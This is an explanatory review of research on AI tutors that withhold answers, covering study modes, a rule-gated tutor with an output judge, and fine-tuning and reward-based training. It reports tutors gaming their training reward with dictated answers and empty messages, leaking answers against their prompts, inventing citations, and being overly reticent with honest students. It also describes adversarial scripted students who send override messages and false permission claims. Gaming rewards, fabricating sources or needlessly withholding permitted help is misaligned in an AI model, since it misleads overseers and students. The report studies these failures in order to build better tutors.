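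The conversation often lacks the information needed to tell these students apart, such as how long they have worked on the problem, what they tried on paper, whether the work is for a grade, and how often they have asked for answers before. Older tutoring systems recorded much of this, and Neagu and colleagues recommend giving such information to both the chatbot and its evaluators. They also want benchmarks to include students who don't follow the tutor's lead; otherwise, a tutor can score well without being tested on such students.

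The student's next step also helps show how they used the answer. If they read the solution to 3x + 5 = 20 and then solve 4x + 7 = 31 alone, they have used it as a worked example. They probably haven't if they instead paste in the next equation from the worksheet.

### Other ways to respond

When a student says "just tell me", a tutor has options between refusing and handing over the solution. It can ask once what the student has tried, which is very little trouble for a student with a good reason for asking. It can also supply the missing knowledge and let the student apply it. In the gradient example, the chatbot gave the general formula, simplified it for this problem and asked the student to apply it. In the judge's example, this counts as a partial reveal and gets a scaffolding score of 3 out of 5, but a good teacher would probably have done the same.

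The tutor can also give the answer and make sure the student still does the work. *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System*, a 2006 paper by Baker, Corbett and others, tried a version of this. Their system gave students who gamed extra exercises on the material they had skipped, while an animated character showed its displeasure. Students gamed less, and those who got many of the extra exercises learned considerably more than gaming students normally did. Because the system used both the exercises and the character, it isn't clear which reduced the gaming. A chat tutor could similarly show why x = 5, then ask the student to solve 4x + 7 = 31 without help.

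Asking for an explanation afterwards may not be enough. In the geometry study, some students had to name a theorem after every correct answer, but on average they didn't start thinking longer about the hints that gave answers away. A student can name a theorem without much thought, but a new equation is harder to fake.

Students may get around any of these arrangements, for example by typing a token attempt to unlock the solution. Baker and colleagues warned in 2004 that redesigning software to block gaming could start an arms race. They also pointed out that most students never gamed the software, so a barrier for everyone could hinder those who were using the help well.

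## Instructions and added checks that hold answers back

A school can do a fair amount to keep a tutor from giving away answers without retraining the model. It can write a better prompt, use an AI company's learning mode, or add programs that decide how much help the tutor may give and check its replies before the student sees them. A prompt is the cheapest option but also the weakest, because nothing checks whether the model followed it.

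### What a tutor prompt can settle

A prompt that only tells the model not to give away the answer leaves it to decide what counts as the answer. A better prompt for 3x + 5 = 20 would rule out 3x = 15 as well as x = 5. It would also cover the situations in which models often go wrong:

- Before helping, find out what the student has tried.
- If a hint fails, switch to another kind of help instead of repeating it.
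- If the student doesn't know a rule, explain it with a different equation.
- After a right answer, ask for the reasoning unless the student has already given it.
- If the student demands the answer, check whether they have said anything new about why they are stuck.

Detailed instructions raised most models' scores on CSTutorBench and TutorMoments, but one prompt may not suit every model. *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) compared three teaching strategies and found that ChatGPT and Gemini did best with a prompt based on Socratic questioning. DeepSeek did worse, and the paper suggests it may need a different prompt or strategy.

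Adding more instructions eventually stops working. *TeachLM* (2025) describes PolyPilot, a tutor that its developers built in early 2024 by prompting GPT-4 to guide students through long research projects. They began with one prompt for each of five stages and kept adding rules until the prompts were 500 to 1,000 words long, but GPT-4 couldn't follow all the rules. Shorter prompts for smaller stages worked better, though the teaching was still limited. The developers then had human tutors check each student's progress between stages, which helped but didn't fix the underlying problems.

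GPT-4 is an old model, and the leakage test by Macina and colleagues showed that some newer ones can follow much stricter prompts. But a tutor that follows instructions better still needs judgement. For example, a prompt might tell the tutor to show a worked example after two failed attempts. If a student types "4?" and then "6?", these could be two guesses or the results of two calculations. Adding a rule that guesses don't count wouldn't solve this, because the tutor would still have to recognise a guess.

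*TeachLM* argues that a prompt can't capture good tutoring because it would have to list the right response to every context, which is impossible at any length. This overstates the problem, since a model with good judgement can fill the gaps a prompt leaves. But if the model lacks that judgement, a school can't supply it by writing more rules.

### Study mode, Guided Learning and learning mode

The three largest US chatbot companies now offer a learning mode, so a student can get a tutor prompt without writing one. Anthropic released the first, for universities, in April 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025), Claude asks questions such as "How would you approach this problem?" instead of solving the problem immediately. Engadget reported in *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* that Anthropic later opened the mode to everyone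 through a menu of writing styles.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with study mode, which asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks what the student has understood. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that it runs on special system instructions that the company wrote with teachers and other experts. OpenAI chose instructions over training because it could revise them quickly, and accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" as a result. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

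Google's Guided Learning, from August 2025, already relied on training. Heymans (2025) writes in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that Google built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini 2.5 because better prompts alone hadn't been enough. Guided Learning breaks problems into steps and asks open-ended questions, and it can add diagrams, videos and quizzes.

### Who can switch the modes off

In ordinary accounts, students choose whether to use these modes, and they can leave study mode by deleting the word "Study" from the message box. By late 2026, OpenAI had given parents and schools more control over that choice. In July, it let parents with an account linked to a teenager's set study mode as the default for new chats. In August, it added Study Hours, a daily period in which new chats start in study mode, and reminders that suggest study mode when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on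 homework (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

These controls are fairly weak. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists both study settings as off by default. A teenager can't change them while the accounts are linked but can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent then gets a notification. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* describes a stronger control for schools and universities. Administrators of some education accounts can require study mode, which removes the button for it. The requirement doesn't cover custom versions of ChatGPT or chats inside a Project, a folder of related work. The page also says that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer.

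Mennuti (2026), in *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead*, announced that Google would soon let teachers lock students' screens to Guided Learning during class. The school needs a paid Google plan, and everyone in the class needs a Chromebook. The lock doesn't help with homework, and ordinary Gemini is becoming easier for students to reach. Torney, in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, reports that Google switched Gemini on by default for many school accounts in August 2026.

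Claude's learning mode now takes more effort to find. According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, the company is removing the styles menu and keeping Learning as a "skill", an add-on that users have to find in a directory, install and activate in a conversation. A student who does all that probably wants to be taught, but one who would benefit from prodding is unlikely to come across it.

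### What independent tests found

*TeachLM* tested all three modes by hand in 2025, on topics ranging from quadratic equations to Latin and black holes. The modes spent almost no time finding out what the student already knew or wanted to learn. When they did ask, they showed little sign of using the answer. They also tended to offer about three options instead of asking open questions, which would have let students explain their own ideas.

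*TeachLM* reports that ChatGPT gave away answers with little prompting. When a student was confused, Gemini and Claude instead kept rephrasing the question or explanation without trying to find out what was confusing. All three wrote too much, and seemed to write more as the conversation went on. These observations are useful, but *TeachLM* gives no counts for them and presents its own trained model as a better approach. The modes may also have changed since.

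For its report on Gemini for schools, Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested what happens when students want the work done for them. Even with Guided Learning switched on, Gemini would write essays and complete problem sets and uploaded worksheets. Students could also return to ordinary Gemini whenever they liked.

For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers used one account registered to a 13-year-old and one to a 17-year-old, and made 40 homework requests from each, before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers. They attached either a set of problems on Pythagoras's theorem or a history writing task, and asked ChatGPT to complete it.

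After the launch, study mode often responded with a pop-up that included the option "Show me the answer". This appeared in 43% of responses to the 13-year-old, whose account had Study Hours on, and in 90% of responses to the 17-year-old. Testers who chose to see the answer usually got it, though ChatGPT occasionally refused to complete the whole assignment. Choosing a different option usually led to real guidance.

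The 13-year-old could also leave study mode during Study Hours by deleting "@study" from a message, once per chat. ChatGPT then completed every assignment. With study mode off from the start, the homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them. The reminder may not have caused the increase, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing.

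In all these requests, testers posed as students who wanted finished work. The results show that study mode offers little resistance to such students, but not how well it teaches those who want to learn. OpenAI says the pop-up gives teenagers agency over how they learn, which is a reasonable aim, but a parent who sets Study Hours probably expects more than a suggestion.

### Taking the decision away from the tutor

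In prompted learning modes, the same model writes the reply and determines how much to reveal. Yusuf Pisan, who teaches computing at the University of Washington Bothell, separated these tasks in a tutor for two data structures courses. His paper, *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (August 2026), sorts help into eight levels, which he calls rungs.

| Rung | What the tutor does |
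|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledges the student's message and encourages them |
| H1 | Restates or clarifies the problem |
| H2 | Points to a relevant concept, slide or definition |
| H3 | Asks a leading question about the next step |
| H4 | Describes the approach in words, without code |
| H5 | Works through a different problem |
| H6 | Outlines the code but leaves the key lines blank |
| H7 | Shows the full solution |

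Before each reply, ordinary programmed rules set the highest rung the tutor may use. They rely mainly on the system's record of what the student has mastered, and allow more help to students who have mastered less. During an exam they allow almost none. Only an instructor can unlock H7. The rules don't use the student's messages as input, so a student can't get a full solution by writing "my teacher said it's OK."

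Two more checks apply to the tutor's replies. A detector, also an ordinary program, looks for solution code and removes it. When a reply is risky, for example because the student is asking about code or trying to trick the tutor, a separate language model judges whether it stays within the limit. The judge can have the tutor rewrite the reply or block it entirely. Pisan prefers rewriting because students who are refused too often may go back to an ordinary chatbot.

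### One request from start to finish

Suppose a student writes a loop that should visit every item in a list, but it runs one time too many because the code uses "less than or equal" instead of "less than". The student pastes in the code and writes, "It crashes. Just fix it." The details of this example are invented, but the steps follow Pisan's system.

1. A small language model labels the message as a demand for a solution and notes that it contains code. It can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so the worst a trick message can do is get the wrong one.
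2. The rules set the limit. This student is good at loops, which would normally mean a low limit such as H2. Because the message contains code, the rules raise it to H4, so the tutor can at least talk about the bug.
3. Another small model suggests a teaching move, such as asking the student to predict what the code will do.
4. The tutor drafts a reply: "You wrote less than or equal where you need less than."
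5. The detector lets this through because it contains no code.
6. The judge compares the draft with the limit and rejects it for naming the bug. It can't see the student's message, so the student can't give it instructions.
7. The tutor rewrites the reply, taking the judge's objection into account: "Look at the last time your loop runs. If the list has three items, which one is it asking for?"

If the rewritten reply had contained forbidden code, the student would have received a stock message pointing them in the right direction. If the reply had explained the fix in different words, the detector would have missed it again.

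The programmed rules set the limit instead of the tutor, but they can't always enforce it. They can reliably keep the tutor off H7, and the detector can remove most code, but a giveaway in plain English gets through unless the judge flags it. A maths tutor would face this problem more often, because so many of its giveaways are ordinary sentences. Pisan says the detector also misses code that is split across several blocks or written in another programming language. The 2024 tutor by Chen, Liu and Duan also filtered its output, but the filter seems to have added little.

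### What each fix exposed

Pisan tuned the system with four scripted students. One was honest but stuck, and one kept demanding the code. Another invented excuses, such as permission from a teaching assistant, and the last wrote messages designed to override the tutor's instructions. He set four targets:

- No solution code that the detector can recognise reaches a student.
- The judge sends back at most 5% of replies to honest requests for help with code, and the system blocks none.
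- At least 95% of replies stay within the limit, according to a stronger language model that audits them afterwards.
- No one passes an exam by tricking the system or because the grader fails.

Ordinary software tests covered the first and last targets. For the other two, Pisan ran the scripted students through the live system, fixed what went wrong and ran them again.

| Run | Replies to honest requests sent back | Replies within the limit |
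|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 54% (about 77% after a correction) |
| Second | 43% | 96% |
| Third | 0% | 96% |
| Final | 0% | 100% |

The first run looked very bad, partly because the auditor hadn't received the course materials that the tutor was quoting and so treated genuine citations as made up. This error accounted for half of the apparent violations. Most of the real violations were fragments of code, such as the first line of a function or a template with blanks, which the detector had let through as harmless. Pisan made the detector stricter for turns in which the tutor isn't allowed to show any code.

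Replies to honest students had a different fault. A student who had mastered a topic got a low limit, even when they needed help finding a bug. The judge was right to send these replies back, but the limit was wrong. Pisan raised it to H4 for students who showed buggy code, yet the judge sent back just as many replies in the second run.

He then had the judge record its reasons. About two thirds of the remaining rejections were for citations the tutor had invented. Its instructions required it to base every claim about the course on the retrieved material, so it made up a source when the system found nothing relevant. The other third were for code above the limit. The system had classed "here is my code, what is wrong?" as a question, so the new H4 rule hadn't applied. Pisan told the tutor to cite only what the system had found, and extended the H4 rule to any message about code.

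After those problems were fixed, the tutor still helped too much, in a subtler way. It followed the ban on code but told the student exactly what the bug was, as in the example above. Pisan changed the tutor's instructions so that it would point to the right area and ask one question, without naming the bug or the fix. One last rejection was the judge's mistake, because it had required a source for a general fact about programming.

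Pisan calls this sequence an "over-help ladder" that runs from obvious leaks to subtle ones. The code fragments and the named bug fit that description. The invented citations, the badly set limit, and the auditor's and judge's errors are different problems, and some of them made the tutor too strict. The sequence is still useful to anyone building a tutor, because it shows that a single failure rate can combine over-help with faults that need the opposite fix.

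The final scores warrant some caution. Each run had only about two dozen student messages, and a tutor that broke its limit on 10% of messages would still finish about 8% of 24-message runs without a violation (0.9^24). Pisan also made his fixes in response to failures on these scripts, so the last run doesn't show how the tutor would handle new students.

### What the checks cost

The checks make the tutor slower. Pisan gives no response times, but the request about the loop takes at least five language model calls, compared with one for an ordinary chatbot. The judge also must approve a risky reply before the student sees it, so the student can't start reading while the tutor is still writing. Money seems to be a smaller concern, since a full test run, including the audit, cost less than a dollar.

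The system also takes a lot of work to set up. It relies on a record of each student's progress through 136 linked learning goals, and on the instructor's slides, assignments and lecture transcripts. A student who opens a chatbot with one homework question has no such record, so the chatbot would have little information for applying the rules.

Strict checks can also hinder honest students. In the first two runs, the judge rejected 43% of the draft replies to students who had asked for help in good faith. The students wouldn't have seen the rejected drafts, but they would have waited longer and might have got a vaguer hint. Pisan considers it worse to block an honest student than to help one slightly too much, so he set a separate target for over-blocking.

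Some students will be frustrated even when the system works as intended. Pisan cites a study of a classroom assistant that never showed solution code, in which students consistently wanted more direct help than was good for them. He also cites early evidence that students find ways around restrictions they consider excessive. His scripted students can demand an answer, but they can't get frustrated and switch to another chatbot, so his tests can't measure how many real students would leave.

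Blocking an answer also doesn't show that the student learned anything. The student with the faulty loop might work out the problem from the tutor's question, try random changes until the program runs, or give up. Pisan's test would count all three as successes because the tutor stayed within its limit. He makes no claim about learning, but plans a controlled study that will test students two weeks after they finish a unit, without a tutor's help. It will compare a group that had no tutor, a group that had this one, and a group that had a version that can explain full solutions.

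## Training a model to teach

Training, unlike prompts and output checks, changes the model itself. Developers have trained models to imitate tutoring conversations, to follow a teacher's instructions more closely, and to get good results with a simulated student. Each approach has its own drawbacks. For example, a model can get worse at solving the problems it is learning to teach.

### Imitating tutors

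In imitation training, or supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts the tutor's next message from the tutoring conversation so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the tutor's actual message more likely. If many tutors in the data respond to x + 5 = 20/3 with "What happened to the 5?", the model becomes more likely to generate similar questions.

Training a model to teach takes many good tutoring conversations, and few are available. *MathDial* (2023) supplied 2,861 between real teachers and a language model playing a student who had made a common mistake in a maths word problem. The teachers had to label their next teaching move before writing each message, and according to *Intent Matters* (2025), this made them choose their moves more deliberately. Open models trained on these conversations told students the solution less often than ChatGPT did and had similar success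 in getting them to solve the problem.

ChatGPT in 2023 was easy to beat at withholding answers. When Zhao and colleagues paired tutors with an ordinary, cooperative simulated student, a model trained on MathDial gave away the answer in up to 40% of conversations, compared with 4% to 14% for three models without such training.

For *SocraticLM*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted far more data than teachers could write, so they had GPT-4 write it. One copy of GPT-4 played the teacher, another the student, and a third, the "dean", checked each of the teacher's messages and could rewrite it before the student saw it. In one conversation, Julie reads 12 pages of a book one day and twice as many the next, but the student thinks she reads 12 on the second day. The teacher's draft asks for 12 times 2. The dean changes it to ask how many pages Julie would have read, so the student has to work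 out that they should multiply.

This produced 35,000 conversations. Liu and colleagues added 22,000 single exchanges in which the student gives a right answer, gives a wrong one, asks a question or goes off topic. They trained ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, on both sets. The resulting tutor, SocraticLM, recognised 83% of wrong answers and 98% of right ones, compared with 76% and 91% for GPT-4. Human annotators also preferred its replies overall.

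These scores depended heavily on the mix of examples. Without the extra wrong answers in its training data, the model recognised only 33% of wrong answers. Without the extra right answers, its score for recognising right ones fell from 98% to 58%, probably because training had biased it towards judging answers wrong. The test exchanges came from the same process as the training data. In GuideEval, which used different conversations, a version of SocraticLM built on another model was the worst of those tested at recognising wrong answers.

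### Forgetting how to solve the problem

Before it was trained as a tutor, ChatGLM3-6B solved 62.4% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. After training on the tutoring conversations alone, it solved 31.2%. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens when training on a new task changes parameters that an earlier task depends on. It is a serious fault in a tutor, which has to check whether a student's step is right.

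When Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary maths problems in with the training conversations, accuracy fell even further, to 15.9%. It came back to 60.6% when they trained the model on the conversations first and then on a much smaller set of problems, about a tenth as many, with different instructions for each kind of data. Without the separate instructions, the score for overall teaching quality fell from 0.62 to 0.02 (GPT-4 scores 0.5), presumably because the model couldn't tell when to teach and when to solve.

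A newer model lost less accuracy. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate about 14,000 artificial tutoring conversations that LLM judges had approved. Its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 79.5% on GSM8K and from 75.4% to 66.0% on the harder MATH500.

### Learning from real tutoring sessions

MathDial and SocraticLM both relied on simulated students. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, October 2025) instead used over 100,000 hours of sessions with real students at Polygence, a company that pairs them with PhD-level tutors for four to six months to work on a project, such as a research paper or a podcast. The researchers transcribed the recordings and removed personal details and interjections such as "gotcha". They then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o with a method that changes relatively few parameters,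 which keeps the cost of training down.

They also trained a simulated student on the students' side of the transcripts. An untrained model playing a student wrote 66 words per message to GPT-4, while real students had written 26. Training brought the simulated student closer to the real ones.

With this student, they compared ordinary chat models with human tutors on six measures.

| | Human tutors | Most ordinary chat models |
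|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor message | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per message that asks any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Known facts about the student that the tutor uncovers | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
| Checks coding skills before a coding project | almost always | 50–80% of the time |

Fine-tuning brought both models closer to the human tutors on all six measures. The student's share of the words roughly doubled, and conversations became about 50% longer. The models quickly learned to write shorter messages but took much longer to learn to ask about a student's background.

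These metrics mostly measure what a conversation looks like. *TeachLM* concedes that a model could do well on all of them by following simple rules in a prompt, without teaching well. None checks whether the tutor gives away answers, gets its facts right or helps anyone learn. The tutor and the simulated student also both learned from Polygence conversations, so the tutor may suit the simulated student better than it would suit a student elsewhere.

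The only human testers were team members pretending to be students, although the paper says that even people with relevant expertise imitate students poorly. Perczel and Chow also run Polygence, which gives them a commercial interest in the value of its data.

Imitation also has a more basic limit, because the model copies whatever the tutors did. Trained human tutors often tell students answers or do the work with them, as the TutorMoments transcripts showed.

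### Following a teacher's instructions

Google took a different approach with the second version of LearnLM. *LearnLM* (2024) explains that schools and companies wanted different and sometimes contradictory things from a tutor. A model that always withholds answers doesn't help a teacher who wants worked examples. Fine-tuning a separate model for each customer would also be expensive, and the work would soon be out of date as better models came out.

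Google trained the model to follow a teacher's system prompt. Each training conversation begins with instructions describing how the tutor behaves in that conversation. If they forbid giving the answer, the tutor in the example doesn't give it. The instructions have to be specific, because vague ones don't help the model predict the tutor's messages, so it learns to ignore instructions. Google mixed these conversations into Gemini's general training instead of training on them afterwards, so that the model wouldn't forget its other skills.

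Google also had people rate replies by how well they followed the teaching instructions, then trained the model towards the replies the raters preferred. This worked significantly better than imitation alone. Ratings of single replies are one suspected reason why chat models give away answers, but they helped here, so their effect evidently depends a great deal on what the raters look for.

To test LearnLM, Google had experienced tutors play students in 49 scenarios, and other experts compared the conversations on a seven-point scale. On average, the experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These percentages are measures of how strongly the experts preferred LearnLM, not win rates. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro best shows the effect of the teaching data, because Google built LearnLM from that model and the data is the main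 difference between them.

The people who had played the students were less impressed and had no clear preference between LearnLM and either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude. One complained that LearnLM was "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed them, and another found it a bit patronising.

Google has since put much of this work into Gemini itself. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), one educator preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro because GPT-4o's replies seemed meant only to "accomplish the task". We can't tell from comments like this how much the teaching data helped, because the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

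### Practising on a simulated student

Reinforcement learning doesn't require people to write example answers. The model tries something, a program scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For a tutor, the score can cover a whole conversation, so training can reward a question that only helps the student five turns later.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used this method in 2025 to train Qwen2.5-7B, with Llama 3.1 8B as the student. Their system is known as TutorRL. For each maths problem, the tutor held eight separate conversations with the student. Afterwards, the student tried to solve the same problem eight times, with the conversation still in front of it. LLM judges also checked whether the tutor had given too much away and whether its style was suitable. The reward for a conversation was:

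reward = S − λ if any judge rejected the conversation, and S otherwise

S is the share of the student's final attempts that were correct, and λ (lambda) is a penalty the researchers choose. Training then made the tutor more likely to produce the messages from conversations that scored above the average of the eight.

Without the penalty, this reward favors a tutor that gives away the answer. Suppose one tutor writes out the solution to 3x + 5 = 20, and its student then has to solve the same equation with "x = 5" in view. The student copies the answer and is right 95% of the time. Another tutor asks good questions, and its student is right 60% of the time. With λ = 0, the first tutor's reward is 0.95 and the second's is 0.60. The first tutor still scores higher with λ = 0.25, which lowers its reward to 0.70, but not with λ = 0.75, which lowers it to 0.20.

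But the right penalty depends on the problem. If a problem is so hard that the guided student solves it only 10% of the time, giving the answer again scores higher than guiding, even with λ = 0.75. These numbers are invented, but the results show the same conflict.

| Version of the tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (points) | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
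| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training with no penalty made the tutor far more likely to give away the answer, even though its prompt forbade this. This version also raised the student's success the most, so choosing a tutor by student success alone would select the worst one. Higher penalties generally reduced both leaks and success, though not steadily, so the exact value mattered less than having a substantial penalty.

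In the same test, a later version of LearnLM, 2.0 Flash, leaked the answer in 0.9% of conversations but raised the student's success by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may withhold too much. That fits the earlier complaint about reticence, but a test that rewards copying will also make any tutor that withholds answers look less effective.

A full reinforcement learning run took about 48 hours on four graphics processors and cost around $400. It also harmed the model's maths less than imitation did. One version lost 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH500, compared with 7.3 and 9.4 for the imitation-trained model. This comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because the researchers set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, 40 times higher for imitation. On MathTutorBench's problem-solving task, scores fell from 87%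 to 79% for the version with λ = 0.75 and to 83% for the version with λ = 1.25.

The reward missed two mistakes in one of the paper's own examples of good guidance. A student meant to square a number on a calculator but pressed the square-root key and got 9. The number was therefore 81, and the correct result is 81², or 6,561. The tutor has the student work out 9², then gives away an incorrect answer by saying it should have been 81, and adds that "we're not giving the answer away".

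TutorRL also did much worse in a later test. Using the strict definition of leakage described earlier, Macina and colleagues found that a TutorRL model leaked in 83% of conversations, only slightly less than the 93% for the model it was trained from.

### Hiding the tutor's messages

In *The Assistance Dilemma* (October 2026), Macina and colleagues changed the test so that the student couldn't pass by copying. They call their method Eduardo. It again uses Llama 3.1 8B as the student, and "frozen" means that the student's parameters never change. Each training conversation goes through these steps:

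1. The researchers start with a pair of problems that need the same method. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the second one by changing the numbers or the story. For 3x + 5 = 20, it might be 4x + 7 = 31.
2. Before any tutoring, the student attempts the second problem 16 times, which gives its starting success rate.
3. The tutor and the student discuss the first problem for up to 22 turns. The tutor doesn't receive the solution, and it never sees the second problem.
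4. A program replaces every message from the tutor with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages in place.
5. The student attempts the second problem another 16 times, with only its own messages to refer to.
6. An LLM judge checks two pass-or-fail conditions. Everything the tutor wrote must be correct, and it must not have handed over the solution.

If the student's success rate rises, the learning gain is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

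gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A student whose success rate goes from 0.25 to 0.55 has improved by 0.30 out of a possible 0.75, so the gain is 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. One that goes from 0.70 to 0.82 also has a gain of 0.40, because it had less room to improve. Without this adjustment, the tutor would get a smaller reward for helping with easier problems. If the success rate falls, the reward is the unadjusted difference.

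A conversation that fails either condition gets −0.2, however much the student gained. In TutorRL, a large enough rise in success could make up for the penalty. Macina and colleagues also reduce the reward for long messages and long private reasoning. For instance, if every message is 300 tokens, twice the allowance, a gain of 0.40 counts as 0.20.

### Why rewarding learning isn't enough

Handing over the answer should no longer help when the tutor's messages are hidden and the test uses a new problem. To check whether the reward would work without these two conditions, Macina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor with the full method, then trained it again with one part missing each time.

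| Version | Learning gain | Conversations with a handover | Wins against human teachers' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Same problem on the final test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's messages left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the conditions, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, but the measured gain barely changed. The reward for learning therefore did almost nothing to discourage the tutor from giving away solutions.

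Suppose the tutor writes out the solution to 3x + 5 = 20, and the student replies, "So I subtract 5 to get 3x = 15, then divide by 3." The program hides the tutor's message but keeps the student's reply. When the student gets 4x + 7 = 31, its earlier reply contains the whole method, just as it would if the student had worked the method out itself.

A person would probably remember more after working out an answer than after being told it, but the frozen student's parameters don't change during the conversation, so it keeps only the text. The same notes are equally useful to it whether it worked out what they say or was told. Training only discourages behaviour that lowers the reward, and telling the student the answer doesn't lower it, so the tutor keeps its initial habit of giving answers away.

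Much of the measured gain also depends little on the tutor. The student gained 0.13 to 0.14 even with models that gave away the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations, and between 0.19 and 0.29 with all the competent tutors. The student's own attempts at the first problem probably help it with the second.

During development, some tutors exploited the reward. They stated the answer and had the student repeat it, which put the answer into the student's notes, or they wrote messages with no content and were rewarded for whatever the student achieved alone. The correctness condition now also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should write or never tries to teach.

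The other rows of the table are harder to interpret. Testing the student on the same problem increased handovers to 47% even with both conditions in place, which makes sense because giving away the answer then raises the gain and works against those conditions. The version with visible messages had the lowest rate, 13%, but this may not reflect better tutoring, because 27% of that tutor's messages were empty and 40% of its conversations were cut short.

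Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, at one size. A run with a different random seed could give different numbers. The difference between 31% and 61% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could be.

### What the trained tutors do better

Macina and colleagues used the same settings to train models of four sizes, two of which had been very poor tutors.

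| Model | Conversations with a handover | Learning gain | Wins against human teachers' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17% → 31% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 30% → 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% → 25% | 0.22 → 0.25 | 38% → 82% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% → 32% | 0.19 → 0.21 | 70% → 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9% → 9% | 0.22 → 0.29 | 82% → 89% |

Only the 14-billion-parameter model gave away far fewer answers after training, and it had given away nearly all of them before. The apparent increase for the 4-billion-parameter model means little because most of its messages before training were empty. The 27-billion-parameter model's rate stayed at 9%, slightly above the Gemini models' rates. Its problem-solving accuracy also stayed the same, whereas imitation training can reduce accuracy.

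The last column shows results from MathTutorBench's reward model, which scores questions higher, on single replies to students in MathDial. On a second set of conversations, the largest model's win rate fell from 84% to 82%.

On TutorMoments with a plain prompt, training raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score for appropriate support from 0.60 to 0.96 and its score for avoiding over-help from 0.52 to 0.76, both above Claude Opus 4.8's scores. Its score for rigour rose from 0.31 to 0.44, slightly below Claude's.

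When the prompt explained what the benchmark rewards, Claude scored 0.92 on rigour and the trained model scored 0.67. So the trained model matches Claude only when neither gets detailed instructions. But it uses less private reasoning, about 155 tokens per message compared with Claude's 369, which would make it quicker to reply.

Macina and colleagues also sorted the model's messages by teaching move. Explanations fell from 18.5% of its moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Requests for the student to justify something rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. The ban on handing over answers accounts for the fall in explanations and supplied answers. The model isn't directly rewarded for asking for justification, but a student that writes out its reasons has more useful notes for the next problem.

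### What got worse or stayed the same

The share of the tutor's moves that set independent work fell to 0%. Setting such work is a way of gradually withdrawing help, which benefits students over several problems. The training conversation covers only one problem, so the tutor was never rewarded for letting the student practise alone. Rewarding it for results over a series of problems might bring independent work back.

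Asking more guiding questions doesn't always improve tutoring. In one example, a sequence starts 2, 6 and triples each time, and the student has to find the third term. The trained tutor asks what the second term is, what the problem tells them to do to get the next term, and what they need to do to 6. The student only has to read two facts from the problem and multiply 6 by 3, though Macina and colleagues present this as the student doing the reasoning. This is close to the over-guiding that teachers criticised in the TutorMoments transcripts.

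The trained tutor was also worse at ending conversations. The 27-billion-parameter model ended 82% of its conversations itself before training but only 53% afterwards, and the rest ran to the turn limit. Its score for factual accuracy in these conversations fell from 4.77 to 4.56 out of 5, even though accuracy was one of the two conditions. Longer conversations give a tutor more chances to make a mistake, which may explain part of the fall.

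Encouragement stayed rare, at about 2% of moves, because a simulated student doesn't need any. *PEARL* (2026), which also trains tutors by reinforcement learning, includes emotional support in its reward. It also varies the simulated student's knowledge, habits of thought and ability to learn. In blind comparisons, people rated its tutor more highly than other open tutoring models.

### One student and one subject

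The most serious limit of this research is that it uses a single frozen student, Llama. Like the simulated student in EducationQ, Llama makes genuine mistakes, but they are a language model's mistakes. Unlike a human student, it doesn't get bored, forget the start of the conversation or hold a misconception for years. A tutor that practises on it for thousands of conversations may learn what works on Llama in particular. The TutorMoments results are some evidence against this, because that test used a different simulated student.

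Yang and colleagues found signs in chess that the choice of simulated student affects how well a tutor learns to teach. They trained one tutor with GPT-5.4 playing the student and another with StudentSim, their simulator built from real players' records. People rated the second tutor higher for accuracy, guidance and personalisation. Only 71.6% of the first tutor's replies were free of misleading errors, and it scored 2.42 out of 5 for personalisation. However, the reward based on StudentSim also included two extra scores for the tutor's explanations, so the change of student may not explain the whole difference.

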